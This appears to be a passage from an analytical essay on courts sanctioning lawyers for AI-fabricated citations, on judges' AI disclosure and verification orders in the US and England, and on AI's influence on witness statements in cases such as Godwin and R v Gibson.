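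*Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, gives the best comparison between signers. Five lawyers signed briefs in which one of them, Sandeep Seth, had used citations and quotations from ChatGPT. None of the other four knew. The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11, publicly admonished them, and set the other penalties individually. Seth had to pay $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in the court. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, a senior colleague, had not read the briefs and had to pay $3,000 each. David Cooper, local counsel, had read both briefs in full but looked up none of the cases, and had to pay $1,000. Michael Doell, an associate who had made small edits to Seth's draft, paid nothing.

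Those four men were equally ignorant of the ChatGPT use, so something else must explain why their fines ranged from zero to $3,000. Doell's junior rank clearly helped him. Reading the briefs probably helped Cooper, though the judge gave more weight to his remorse. Cooper accepted that he should have checked and gave up local counsel work for a year, whereas Joe and Kula pointed to their firm's ban on AI and accepted no blame. A judge may decide that relying on a colleague is no excuse for breaking the rule, but still treat some kinds of reliance as much worse than others when setting the fine.

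### What a check catches

The Lexos briefs are also a good test of whether checking catches the errors. The judge listed problems with eleven authorities. One, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and another was a real case with the wrong citation. The other nine were real and correctly cited, but their quotations were invented or their holdings did not support the point.

In one of them, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of an expert's evidence because he relied on a wrong reading of a patent. Seth's brief attributed to that decision a quotation advising judges not to exclude evidence simply for that reason. The signer would have caught all eleven problems by reading each decision against the sentence that cites it, but only one or two with a quick search.

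Knowing where the citations came from would have helped with the rest. In the second prompt, Seth told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion, with case law in support. A colleague who had seen that prompt would have known to distrust the most helpful quotations and could have read those cases first. Schwartz's prompts in Mata would also have shown a colleague what to distrust. Local counsel who has only a finished PDF doesn't know which tool was used, and so can't follow the ABA committee's advice to match the checking to the tool and the task.

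A defender of the signature could reply that signers should treat every draft as if a chatbot had written it. For a short motion that is probably the right policy. On a long brief, it means spending as much time on cases that an associate has already read as on cases that nobody has opened, and a signer who runs out of time has no good way to decide what to leave. The argument seems to me—

on this evidence—better suited to deciding who should pay than to finding the errors.

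Courts may also expect lawyers to check citations in filings that opposing counsel signed. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictional. The court did not sanction him, but it held that answering the other side's argument includes a basic check of the cases it cites.

### When a signer has to ask

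None of these rulings rests on a duty to ask colleagues about AI. Wilner came close in Lacey, when he remarked that the K&L Gates lawyers had not asked Copeland whether he had used it. But AI use is now so common that lawyers have largely lost the old reason for not asking, which was that a colleague who cited a case had at least seen it.

Joe and Kula argued that they had no reason to suspect Seth, who belonged to another firm and was not subject to their ban. The Kansas judge answered that any reasonably competent lawyer should by now know the risk of unverified AI research. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 similarly quotes the Fifth Circuit as saying that ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse, if it ever was. A signer can still rely on a colleague to some extent, but that reliance should be based on what the colleague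 has done with the particular document. A colleague's statement that "I have read all 30 cases" justifies more reliance than a good reputation does, but Anderson's case shows that even this isn't a complete defense.

The duty to ask is much clearer after a specific warning. On November 18, 2025, Anderson's opponents pointed out a quotation in her motion that did not exist. The same day, her staff caught the law clerk using AI in two other cases. Either fact alone should have prompted a question about the clerk's research. Anderson did not connect the two, and a week later she filed another brief without rechecking the motion. Kearney's chambers found eight defective citations in the motion. In Wadsworth, the defendants raised the possibility of AI use on January 29, 2025, but the lawyers did not discover the mistake until the judge demanded an explanation on February 6.

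Fainter signs are harder to judge. The invented cases in Wadsworth had no page references, and some lacked the full dates that a legal database supplies automatically. The judge thought Morgan and Goody would have noticed these gaps if they had looked. In Kansas, Cooper had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, and the judge counted this against him. That seems a little harsh, because people leave citations incomplete too.

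The signer may also need to ask the client about AI use. Lawyers tend to think of AI text as coming from juniors and contractors, but clients can introduce it too. In Al-Haroun, which the English court heard alongside Ayinde, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that in Couvrette, an Oregon case, one of the plaintiffs may have helped generate false citations, which the lawyers did nothing to verify. The court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

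### Local counsel, who have to sign

Courts require local counsel because they want someone they know to vouch for lawyers from elsewhere. The blog IPDE quotes a rule of Delaware's federal court that requires Delaware lawyers to file all the papers in a case. Local counsel can therefore sign a document they had no part in writing and saw only just before the deadline.

According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November 2026 that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

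The Mississippi court was much less forgiving in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where out-of-state lawyers on both sides had separately filed motions citing cases invented by AI tools. Neither side's local counsel knew about the AI. Shauncey Ridgeway had discussed the drafts with her co-counsel but had not reviewed the citations. Mark McClinton did not know his co-counsel was filing the motions. He had let her add his signature to earlier ones without reading them. The judge fined Ridgeway and McClinton $1,000 each and removed them from the case along with the lawyers who had used AI, so both clients needed new lawyers.

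Here is how local counsel fared in five federal courts:

| Court | Local counsel's contact with the draft | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Goody: none before filing | $1,000 fine |
| Pennsylvania | Jeffrey Goldin: signed and filed without checking the cases | Had to send the ruling and his AI policy to a lawyers' association |
| Kansas | Cooper: read it in full on the day it was due | Public admonishment, $1,000 fine |
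| Mississippi | Ridgeway: discussed it with the drafter; McClinton: none before filing | $1,000 fine each, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| Delaware | Received it at the last minute | None, despite a finding of breach |

Late arrival can't by itself explain the Delaware result, because Cooper also received his drafts on the day they were due. Taking responsibility can't either, since Ridgeway and McClinton did that and lost the case. Judges have a lot of discretion. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports a harsher finding in Couvrette, where the court held that local counsel's violation was willful. Local counsel can predict from these rulings that a court will find a breach, but not how severe the consequences will be.

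### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb blame that belongs elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who had little recent practice at flying the aircraft by hand at that height, had to take over while it was in a confusing state. They received much of the public blame.

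Local counsel and juniors look like good candidates for this treatment. Anderson first responded to the false citations by firing the law clerk, and Doell had to edit a brief by a lawyer with thirty years' experience whom nobody expected him to question.

The usual reply is that a signer has far more control than those pilots, who had only a few minutes to correct a falling plane. The signer can read the cases, ask for an extension or refuse to sign. The Kansas judge said Joe and Kula could have avoided the whole problem by leaving their names off. Judges have also tended to shift blame from subordinates to their superiors. Kearney called the firing of the clerk a "misallocation of responsibility", and the Kansas judge held that Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

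That reply seems right for senior lawyers, but it is weaker for someone like Cranford, whose supervisor had added the false citations. Cranford had about as much practical freedom to challenge his boss as Doell had to challenge Seth, yet Doell received only an admonishment and Cranford's penalties were much heavier. Cranford had drafted and filed the motions himself, which justifies some difference, though perhaps not that much.

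Elish's objection applies most strongly to firms. Morgan & Morgan had launched the platform that generated Ayala's fake cases. Rule 11 would normally make the firm share liability, but the judge spared it because it had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala did. Afterwards the firm made users acknowledge that they must independently verify the output. That may make some of them more careful, but it doesn't make the tool less likely to generate fake cases, and it gives the firm another reason to blame the next user. In Johnson, the judge also took no action against the firm, Butler Snow, after finding that it "acted reasonably", according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

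The Kansas judge ordered Joe, the firm's managing partner, to adopt procedures for ensuring that the firm's citations were accurate, since a ban on AI alone would do nothing about drafts from co-counsel outside the firm. Goldin, the local counsel in Philadelphia, negotiated a more specific arrangement. Anderson's firm must now send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the authorities it cites. This gives him the time and the cases he needs to make the checks he was already certifying with his signature, but the arrangement does not require Anderson's firm to tell him which parts came from AI.

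## What courts ask lawyers to disclose

Many American courts require lawyers to disclose their use of AI to the judge, but not to each other. Lawyers can disclose only what they know, so such a rule might also lead colleagues to tell each other when they have used AI. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the rule is worded.

Judges ask lawyers for origin disclosures and verification certificates, which are easy to confuse. An origin disclosure states that someone used AI, and sometimes where and how. A verification certificate is a signed statement that someone has checked the content, regardless of who or what wrote it. A lawyer who has read every case in a brief can sign a verification certificate without speaking to anyone, but can't tell from reading whether a colleague used ChatGPT to write part of the brief. Most American orders combine the two, requiring a lawyer who used AI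 to say so and to certify that the content has been checked.

### How the orders began

On May 30, 2023, five days after Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT in Mata, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas began requiring everyone appearing in his cases to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. This was an early standing order on AI. A standing order is a judge's general instruction for every filing in their cases. Lawyers gave Starr the certificate when they first appeared, before most of the briefs existed. Because it was a promise about future work, it gave nobody a reason to ask who had written what in a particular draft.

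Other courts soon followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.D. Texas Bankruptcy Court (Not Just a Single Judge) Issues Order* (2023) quotes a general order from the bankruptcy court in Starr's district. The order required a check of AI-drafted language but no statement from those who had not used AI. *Judicial Orders*, a table kept by the electronic evidence organization EDRM, lists orders issued by mid-July 2023 by judges in Pennsylvania, Ohio and a Texas state court.

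In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule for all its appeals that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed the generated text for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were responsible for their filings anyway. At least one judge has also withdrawn an AI order. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his after almost a year because it was slightly burdensome and no longer necessary.

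### What the orders demand

The Northern District of Texas now has a local rule that applies to all its civil judges. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an English consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, quotes the September 2024 version. Lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. They have to identify the AI-written parts only if the judge asks.

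José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, issued an order in May 2025, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, that requires lawyers who used generative AI to say so, identify "precisely what portion or portions" contain its output, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that every citation has been verified. Few judges seem to go that far. Palk, a judge in Oklahoma, asks in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* for the name of the tool and a certificate of accuracy, but does not ask lawyers to identify the AI-generated passages.

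Judge Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, who sits in Jacksonville, requires a certificate at the end of every filing. Under *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer certifies either that nobody used generative AI in drafting the filing or that the filer "or another human" personally reviewed any AI-drafted language, "even if later edited by a human". In the second case, the lawyer also certifies that the citations are real and accurately reflect what the authorities say. The words about editing matter because, after two rounds of revision, a lawyer may sincerely regard a paragraph as the firm's own work when it may still cite an invented case.

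Bankruptcy lawyers in San Diego have had a form for disclosing AI use since January 2026, the *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, 2026). It has a space for the names of the programs and a certification that the filers checked the document using print reporters, traditional databases "or other reliable means outside of AI". Most of that wording matches the Texas bankruptcy order of 2023. The words "outside of AI" are new, presumably because traditional databases now include AI.

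Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade, wanted a statement on the face of the filing. Its *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, order 26-04 of January 15, 2026, supplied two sentences to copy, one saying that generative AI had helped prepare the filing and the other certifying that it had been checked. Christopher Benjamin, a county court judge there, explained the order to local lawyers in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* and added a similar disclosure to the article. His readers therefore know that AI had a part in the article, but not whether it supplied the legal references or only polished the wording.

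A few judges have banned AI. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, reported that Judge Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio prohibited it except for information from legal search engines. Legal search engines now write answers and draft arguments, so this exception, which looked narrow at the time, could today cover much of what other judges want lawyers to disclose.

### What the signer would have to find out

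The hypothetical brief with 30 citations is a fair test of these orders. Co-counsel took 18 of the citations from one chatbot, and the partner took three from another. Local counsel received the finished PDF on Friday afternoon and didn't know that either of them had used a chatbot.

| Requirement | What local counsel would need to learn | Does it make local counsel ask? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that AI was used (Northern District of Texas, Miami-Dade) | Whether anyone in the chain used AI | No. A lawyer who has heard of no AI use files without a statement |
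| Passages, tool and manner of use (Arteaga) | Which parts came from which chatbot, and what each user asked it to do | Only after learning that somebody used AI |
| A form naming the programs (San Diego) | Which programs colleagues used | Only after learning that somebody used AI |
| No AI, or human review (Berger) | Either that nobody used AI, or that someone has properly checked any text it wrote | Yes, unless local counsel does the whole check alone |
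| No AI at all (Newman) | That nobody used it, outside the exception | It should, but local counsel signs nothing that says so |

The most important part of a disclosure rule is what it requires a lawyer to file when there appears to be nothing to disclose. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief carries no statement if it was written without AI or if its signer hasn't been told that AI was used. The judge can't tell these cases apart, and nothing prompts the signer to ask. Under such a rule, Cranford, in Johnson v. Dunn, could have filed his motions in good faith without mentioning AI, because only Reeves knew it had been used.

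Berger's certificate is better in this respect because every filing needs one, and local counsel can't honestly choose "no AI" without asking the other lawyers. The certificate's other option is less demanding. It applies "to the extent that" someone used generative AI, so a lawyer who has checked every sentence and read all 30 cases can sign it without knowing whether anyone used AI. For that lawyer, it works well as a verification certificate.

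A lawyer who relies on "another human" can end up signing a false certificate. The associate in the example looked up co-counsel's 18 cases, but only to confirm that they existed. Local counsel might hear "the associate checked those" and sign, even though one of the cases doesn't support the sentence citing it. None of these orders lets a lawyer answer "I don't know", which would have been local counsel's honest answer that Friday.

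Arteaga's order would be hard to follow even for someone who knew exactly how a draft was produced. In the example, the associate built the draft around a chatbot's headings and sequence of arguments. It isn't obvious whether those pages "contain the generated content" if the associate wrote every sentence. People also lose track of where material came from, as Copeland did within days in Lacey.

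Lacey is nevertheless the case where a rule requiring only disclosure might have helped most, since Copeland signed the brief and knew about the AI. But disclosure rules apply to the document filed with the court, not to an outline emailed to another firm. A lawyer can comply by adding the disclosure heading just before filing, after the colleagues who could have used the information have finished their work.

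### Hessert and the certificate everyone signs

Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025), in the federal court in Colorado, requires every filing from December 1, 2025 to include a certificate stating whether anyone used generative AI. The certificate must be "signed by all individuals who contributed to the drafting", not only the filer. If anyone used AI, each signer must certify that the filer or another human personally reviewed the AI language, edited or not, and that the citations refer to real authorities. Wang may strike a filing without a proper certificate, but the party can correct it and file again.

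For the Friday brief, someone would have to collect signatures from co-counsel, the associate and the partner, each of whom would have to read a sentence about AI before signing. Co-counsel, who never meant to hide anything, would probably mention the outline. Reeves would have had to either admit he used ChatGPT or sign a false statement to a federal judge, which is much harder to do than leave a question unasked. The contractor in Alberta might have lied anyway, but he would have had to sign the false statement himself.

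The order and its sample certificates don't fully match. A contributor may be a paralegal, an intern or the client, but the samples mention only "undersigned counsel". One sample also states that the client consented to the use of AI and that counsel of record manually reviewed all the authorities, though the order doesn't require consent and would accept another human's review. The order also doesn't make clear whether writing an outline counts as drafting. Each contributor has to vouch for AI language anywhere in the filing, so co-counsel who wrote an outline would be certifying what happened to it after they handed it over. A partner who later adds three citations can make everyone else's certificate wrong.

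In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked Wang to drop the requirement. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, violated due process and equal protection, amounted to legislating from the bench, and encroached on work product, the material a lawyer prepares for a case and can normally keep from the other side. Wang rejected the request on April 17, 2026, explaining in a single sentence that the arguments were "without merit".

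The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) gives the reasoning that Wang did not. Courts already make lawyers state how many words a brief contains, when they served it on the other side and who paid for an amicus brief (one from an outsider to the case), and nobody treats these requirements as free speech problems. This argument seems right about the First Amendment, but it doesn't address work product. Hessert also appears to have been representing himself, so the case didn't test how lawyers at three firms would collect one another's signatures, or what happens when one refuses. The ruling shows that one trial judge will enforce such a certificate, but it doesn't bind other judges, and it would be a stretch to read it as approving a more intrusive order like Arteaga's.

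### Florida tries disclosure and gives it up

Florida's state courts went through several versions of this requirement in five months. On May 19, Miami-Dade replaced its January order with the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, order 26-15. The old certificate stated that the citations "have been independently reviewed" but didn't specify who had reviewed them. The new one required signers to certify that they had personally read and verified every citation. This was a big improvement because a signer in the position of LoDuca or Cranford could no longer rely on a colleague's unspecified check.

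The new order also stopped requiring lawyers to disclose AI research platforms used only for routine research, or AI used only for grammar, spelling or clarity. An order in neighboring Broward County had required lawyers to name the specific tool even when AI had only helped with research, according to the Jax Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*.

On May 28, nine days after Miami-Dade's revision, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred the state's courts from requiring lawyers or litigants to disclose AI use or make any local certification about it, starting June 15. Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of different obligations. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026) then rescinded that circuit's own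 AI order.

The replacement verification rule, set out in the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, applies to anyone who signs a filing. Signers represent that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can sanction them when that is untrue. Neither the signer nor the judge has to know whether AI was involved.

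This is simpler, and it would have covered the invented cases in all the court disputes described so far. It is less clear whether it covers real cases with invented quotations or misdescribed holdings, which made up most of the problems in the Kansas briefs, though a court could decide that "accurately cited" rules those out too. Berger's certificate is plainer because it requires citations to accurately reflect the contents of the authority. As a federal judge, she isn't subject to the state court's order, so a Jacksonville lawyer may have to certify something about AI in federal court that state judges are forbidden to ask for.

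### The English answer: name a responsible lawyer

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, took much the same view of lawyers' arguments in its interim proposals of February 2026. It saw no need for any further rule about AI in statements of case (which set out each side's claims) or skeleton arguments (the English counterpart of briefs), as long as the document names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it.

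The working group gave several reasons. Legal software increasingly has AI built in, so lawyers may soon find it difficult to say when they have used it. A duty to disclose would have to define which uses count, and the group disagreed about whether to include AI in legal research software. It also worried that a statement about AI would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. It saw some benefit in the transparency of naming the tool, but feared that people would start to think of the tool as responsible for the content.

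The Council kept to this position in its final report in late October. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes its conclusion that regulation should start with lawyers and their professional regulators. The Council does want declarations of AI use for witness statements and expert reports, where the evidence is supposed to be a particular person's own. For lawyers' documents, it recommended a practice direction (official instructions on court procedure) to bring together the existing rules on accuracy, verification and responsibility. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that it rejected general duties for lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools. It also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents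 in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

English judges can still ask lawyers about their use of AI. Their guidance of October 2025, which the interim report quotes, says lawyers who use AI responsibly generally have no reason to mention it, but judges may sometimes need to confirm that a lawyer has independently verified AI research. Singapore's courts also reserve the right to ask. New South Wales goes further and requires lawyers who use AI to prepare written submissions to verify, in the submissions themselves, that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

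Naming a responsible lawyer tells the court who is accountable for a filing, but it doesn't help that lawyer find out what colleagues did. The filings in *Mata* and *Johnson* had lawyers' names on them. The English proposals leave it to the named lawyer's firm or chambers to make sure the lawyer has that information. That is a fair division of labor if firms do it, and the High Court in *Ayinde* had already told their leaders to take practical steps.

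### The arguments about telling the court

The Council is right to worry about definitions, because American judges have not agreed on a definition. Ballard Spahr contrasts Judge Cole, who required disclosure of any AI tool used for research or drafting, with Judge Vaden of the Court of International Trade, whose order covered only text drafted with the help of generative AI. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for cases and then wrote the text without AI would have to disclose that to Cole but probably not to Vaden. Yet that lawyer is more likely to cite a fake case than one who had AI rephrase a finished paragraph.

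Benjamin's rule of thumb for Miami-Dade lawyers was to disclose a tool that creates new content but not one that merely checks or reformats existing content. The two are hard to separate in practice, as Deloitte's attempt to "complete and format" its footnotes showed. An exemption for polishing tools, like the one on the San Diego form, could easily lead someone to leave out a use like Deloitte's. Judges could avoid the problem by requiring lawyers to disclose every use of AI, but then nearly every brief would carry the statement and judges would learn nothing from it.

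This also weakens the claim that disclosure helps judges decide what to check. Suppose a judge receives 100 briefs and AI helped with 80 of them. If the lawyers disclose this in all 80, the judge's clerks can set aside only 20. If they disclose it in only ten, those ten probably come from lawyers who read the order, thought about the risk and looked up their cases, so the bad citations are more likely to be in the other 70. Disclosure with Arteaga's level of detail would be more useful if lawyers marked the right passages, because clerks could go straight to them.

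Opponents of disclosure also expect satellite disputes, which are arguments about compliance that don't bear on who should win the case. Some orders make these disputes more likely. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida let any party file a motion about a deficiency in another party's disclosure. Berger can strike a filing that lacks the certificate, with no chance to amend, even if the lawyer used no AI and every citation is sound. A lawyer could comb through an opponent's accurate brief for signs of ChatGPT. It is unclear how often this has happened, and the Florida Supreme Court did not mention such disputes when it ended the local orders.

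Hessert's work-product objection is stronger against orders that require lawyers to explain how they used AI than against orders that only require them to say whether they used it. Disclosing that a brief was drafted with ChatGPT reveals almost nothing about strategy, but a careful lawyer's prompts might set out the weak points of the client's case. Those prompts are also what a supervising lawyer would most like to see, and a firm can show them to its own partner without giving them to the other side. This is a good reason to separate what lawyers tell their colleagues from what they tell the court.

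The best argument for origin disclosure is probably deterrence. A lawyer who has to write "ChatGPT" above a signature may stop and read the cases again. Benjamin argues that disclosure makes lawyers confirm that they have verified everything, and stresses that it implies no misconduct. But a disclosure requirement can only remind signers who know AI was used, and it does little to persuade those who would rather keep quiet, because a judge has no reason to ask how an accurate brief was written. Requiring lawyers to certify that someone has read every case would remind them just as well, and would also reach signers who don't know AI was used.

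This suggests that a court that mainly wants accurate citations should ask every signer for a verification certificate that doesn't mention AI. If it also wants lawyers to find out what their colleagues did, it should do something closer to what Wang does. A sentence about AI on the first page does little for either goal.

### Whether the orders work

There seems to be no good evidence that AI orders reduce false citations, or that lawyers comply with them. The Florida Supreme Court relied on the need for uniform rules rather than on results, and Judge Fuentes withdrew an order based on personal impressions. Better models and tools may explain most of the recent slowdown in Charlotin's count, so the slowdown doesn't show whether the orders work. A simple comparison of courts with and without orders would also be misleading, since judges often write these orders in response to a fake case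 they have just found.

Compliance is difficult to measure or enforce because a filing with no statement may come from a lawyer who used no AI, one who hid its use, or one who didn't know that AI had written the draft. Miami-Dade County, Florida, required disclosure from January 15 to June 15, 2026. A researcher could roughly estimate compliance by comparing how many filings from those months carried the statement with how many showed signs of AI drafting in a test like Stanford HAI's in Santa Clara County. If a third showed signs of AI drafting but only a few percent carried the statement, most of the AI use would have gone unreported.

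## Documents whose value depends on who wrote them

A judge can check a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, because the cited cases are public and the judge can read them to see whether each one supports the point. A certificate that someone has read all the cases is therefore about as useful for a brief written by a chatbot as for one written by an associate.

Testimony is different because it has value only as a particular person's own account or judgment. Suppose a witness remembers that a driver "seemed in a hurry", and a chatbot changes this to "was speeding". There is often no camera footage, and any that exists might show the car's speed but not what the witness noticed. A court therefore can't establish whose account it is reading by checking the facts afterwards.

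Having the witness sign a statement and face questions about it may not ensure that it matches what the witness remembers. People will probably sign a slightly firmer version of what they remember, especially if it reads better than their own. In English civil trials the written statement usually replaces the witness's main spoken evidence, so the judge may never hear the account in the witness's unprepared words. Cross-examination comes later, when the witness has had months to get used to the firmer version.

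Judges may therefore welcome AI in one document from a person without a lawyer and distrust it in another. According to the law firm CMS, Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from such people "easier to digest". Two months earlier, a High Court judge in Leeds had treated two people's evidence with caution because they had put their witness statements through ChatGPT.

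### Tidying, transcribing, translating and rewriting

In the Leeds case, *Godwin v Godwin*, two brothers disputed how to lay their father's body to rest. The defendant and his former wife said that a "digital assistant" had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. They said they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged a word.

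Judge Klein was not convinced. In the passages quoted in Doughty Street's *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, he reasoned that both were capable people who could have used the spelling checker in Word. He found the phrase "digital assistant" odd, and thought ChatGPT might have supplied it or the defendant might have chosen it to obscure what he had used. Nobody had given him the first drafts. The phrase seems weak evidence, since people do write stiffly in court documents. The missing drafts matter much more, because comparing them with the final statements would have taken a few minutes and shown exactly what ChatGPT had changed.

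Doughty Street sets out a decent case for letting witnesses use such help: word processors already suggest phrasing, and AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education to explain themselves. But a language model asked to fix grammar may also improve the story. The witness may not notice, and Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* points out that a court may be unable to separate the grammar fixes from the changes to the story.

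A transcription tool that turns "I didn't see him" into "I did see him" does more damage than one that repairs a sentence, even though a transcript is supposed to contain the witness's own words. The Civil Justice Council's interim report classed transcription with spelling checks as an "administrative" use that needs no declaration, and noted that no general rule makes a lawyer check an automatic transcript. The problem extends beyond civil trials. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". A recording would settle most arguments about a transcript if someone has kept it.

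AI translation changes every word of a statement, but it may be the easiest of these uses to police because anyone who doubts the English text can check it against what the witness wrote. English procedure already requires the foreign-language original and a translation that the translator certifies as accurate. The Council asked whether to also allow publicly available machine translation, as long as the party names the tool and the other side can run its own check.

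Solicitors were rewriting witnesses' evidence long before ChatGPT existed. Under Practice Direction 57AC, which covers trial statements in England's main business courts, a lawyer may take primary responsibility for the drafting but must not go beyond the notes of what the witness said. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, explain that lawyers may also suggest relevant facts that a draft has missed. Some lawyers go much too far, and in *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013) a judge struck out parts of a statement that were legal argument.

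It would be odd to treat a paragraph polished by a solicitor as the witness's own words but one polished by a chatbot as contaminated. The best reason to trust the solicitor somewhat more is that they have usually heard the witness speak, owe duties to the court and can explain why a phrase changed, but this doesn't make the paragraph any closer to what the witness said. In both cases, the court can judge the paragraph much better if it can see the account the witness gave before getting any help.

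Courts are also less strict when less is at stake. CMS notes that Garfield AI, an authorized English law firm built around AI, won its first trial in May 2026, a small claim over a freelancer's unpaid fees. The firm's system had prepared the witness statements. Small claims have looser rules for writing statements, and asking for recordings and drafts would be disproportionate in a dispute over a few thousand pounds.

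### When AI shapes the evidence

In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a genuine interview with a victim. He asked it for the most impactful victim personal statement possible, one that would put the offense in a higher sentencing category and "make a judge or reader weep".

Copilot's statement drew on what the victim had said, so it might well have passed a fact-check. Even so, according to Dolan and Hill, the court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The sentencing judge had recognized the rhetoric and used only a few facts that the victim had described, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. The appeal judges were satisfied that those facts were genuine and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this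 ground of appeal failed. Dolan and Hill argue that the court was condemning the corruption of the evidence rather than the technology. That seems right, because a skilled human speechwriter with the same instructions would have done the same harm.

AI can also influence testimony without writing any of it. In *R v FGD*, a rape trial in Lewes, the complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination, and the court ordered an examination of her phone. It found AI-generated practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers, and the trial judge stopped the case. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the questions and answers amounted to coaching, which English law forbids whoever does it, but sent the case back for a retrial.

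The timing helped to save the prosecution. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* explains that police had recorded the complainant's main evidence before she consulted the AI tool, so only her answers in cross-examination were tainted. Without a dated recording, nobody could have shown which evidence came before she used the tool. The court thought her case "unlikely to be an isolated example". A nervous witness can rehearse with a chatbot at home and may not know that this is forbidden.

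### "Generated or influenced"

According to Legal Futures, the Civil Justice Council recommended in its final report of October 2026 that witnesses of fact (people who testify to what they saw or did) be required to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. A lawyer's own signed statement would need a declaration only if the lawyer was giving evidence as a witness of fact. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would still have to turn the recommendation into a rule.

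The test concerns the result, not the tool, so the declaration wouldn't rule out any particular software, as Carolino notes. This avoids much of the trouble American judges have had in defining AI use. A witness could use a spelling checker that contains a language model and still sign honestly, as long as the evidence stayed the same.

It does create a different uncertainty, about what counts as influence. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that even routine preparation and research might count. If a manager asks a chatbot to summarize old emails before writing about a meeting, the summary may affect which parts of the meeting the manager remembers. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers accepts that witnesses should use AI only for things like grammar and spelling, but Legal Futures reports that the association had doubts about a declaration,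 partly because of how the documents that witnesses rely on may themselves have been produced.

The final report also changed who would make the declaration in ordinary civil trials. Under the interim version, the lawyer would have declared that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Under the final version, the witness would declare this. But the witness may not know whether the firm's software summarized the interview before a trainee wrote it up, and the solicitor may not know what the witness typed into a phone the night before. To make the declaration truthfully, either would have to ask the other. Reed Smith advises lawyers to agree with witnesses at the outset which tools they may use, which is a sensible way to start.

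The declaration would be hard to enforce. Doughty Street doubts that courts can reliably identify forbidden AI use without an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign, and worries about side disputes over who used what. The working group had identified part of the problem in February, warning that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep their notes or recordings of the interview. A duty to keep these records would probably be more useful than the declaration, because it would help even when the witness had signed in good faith but was wrong.

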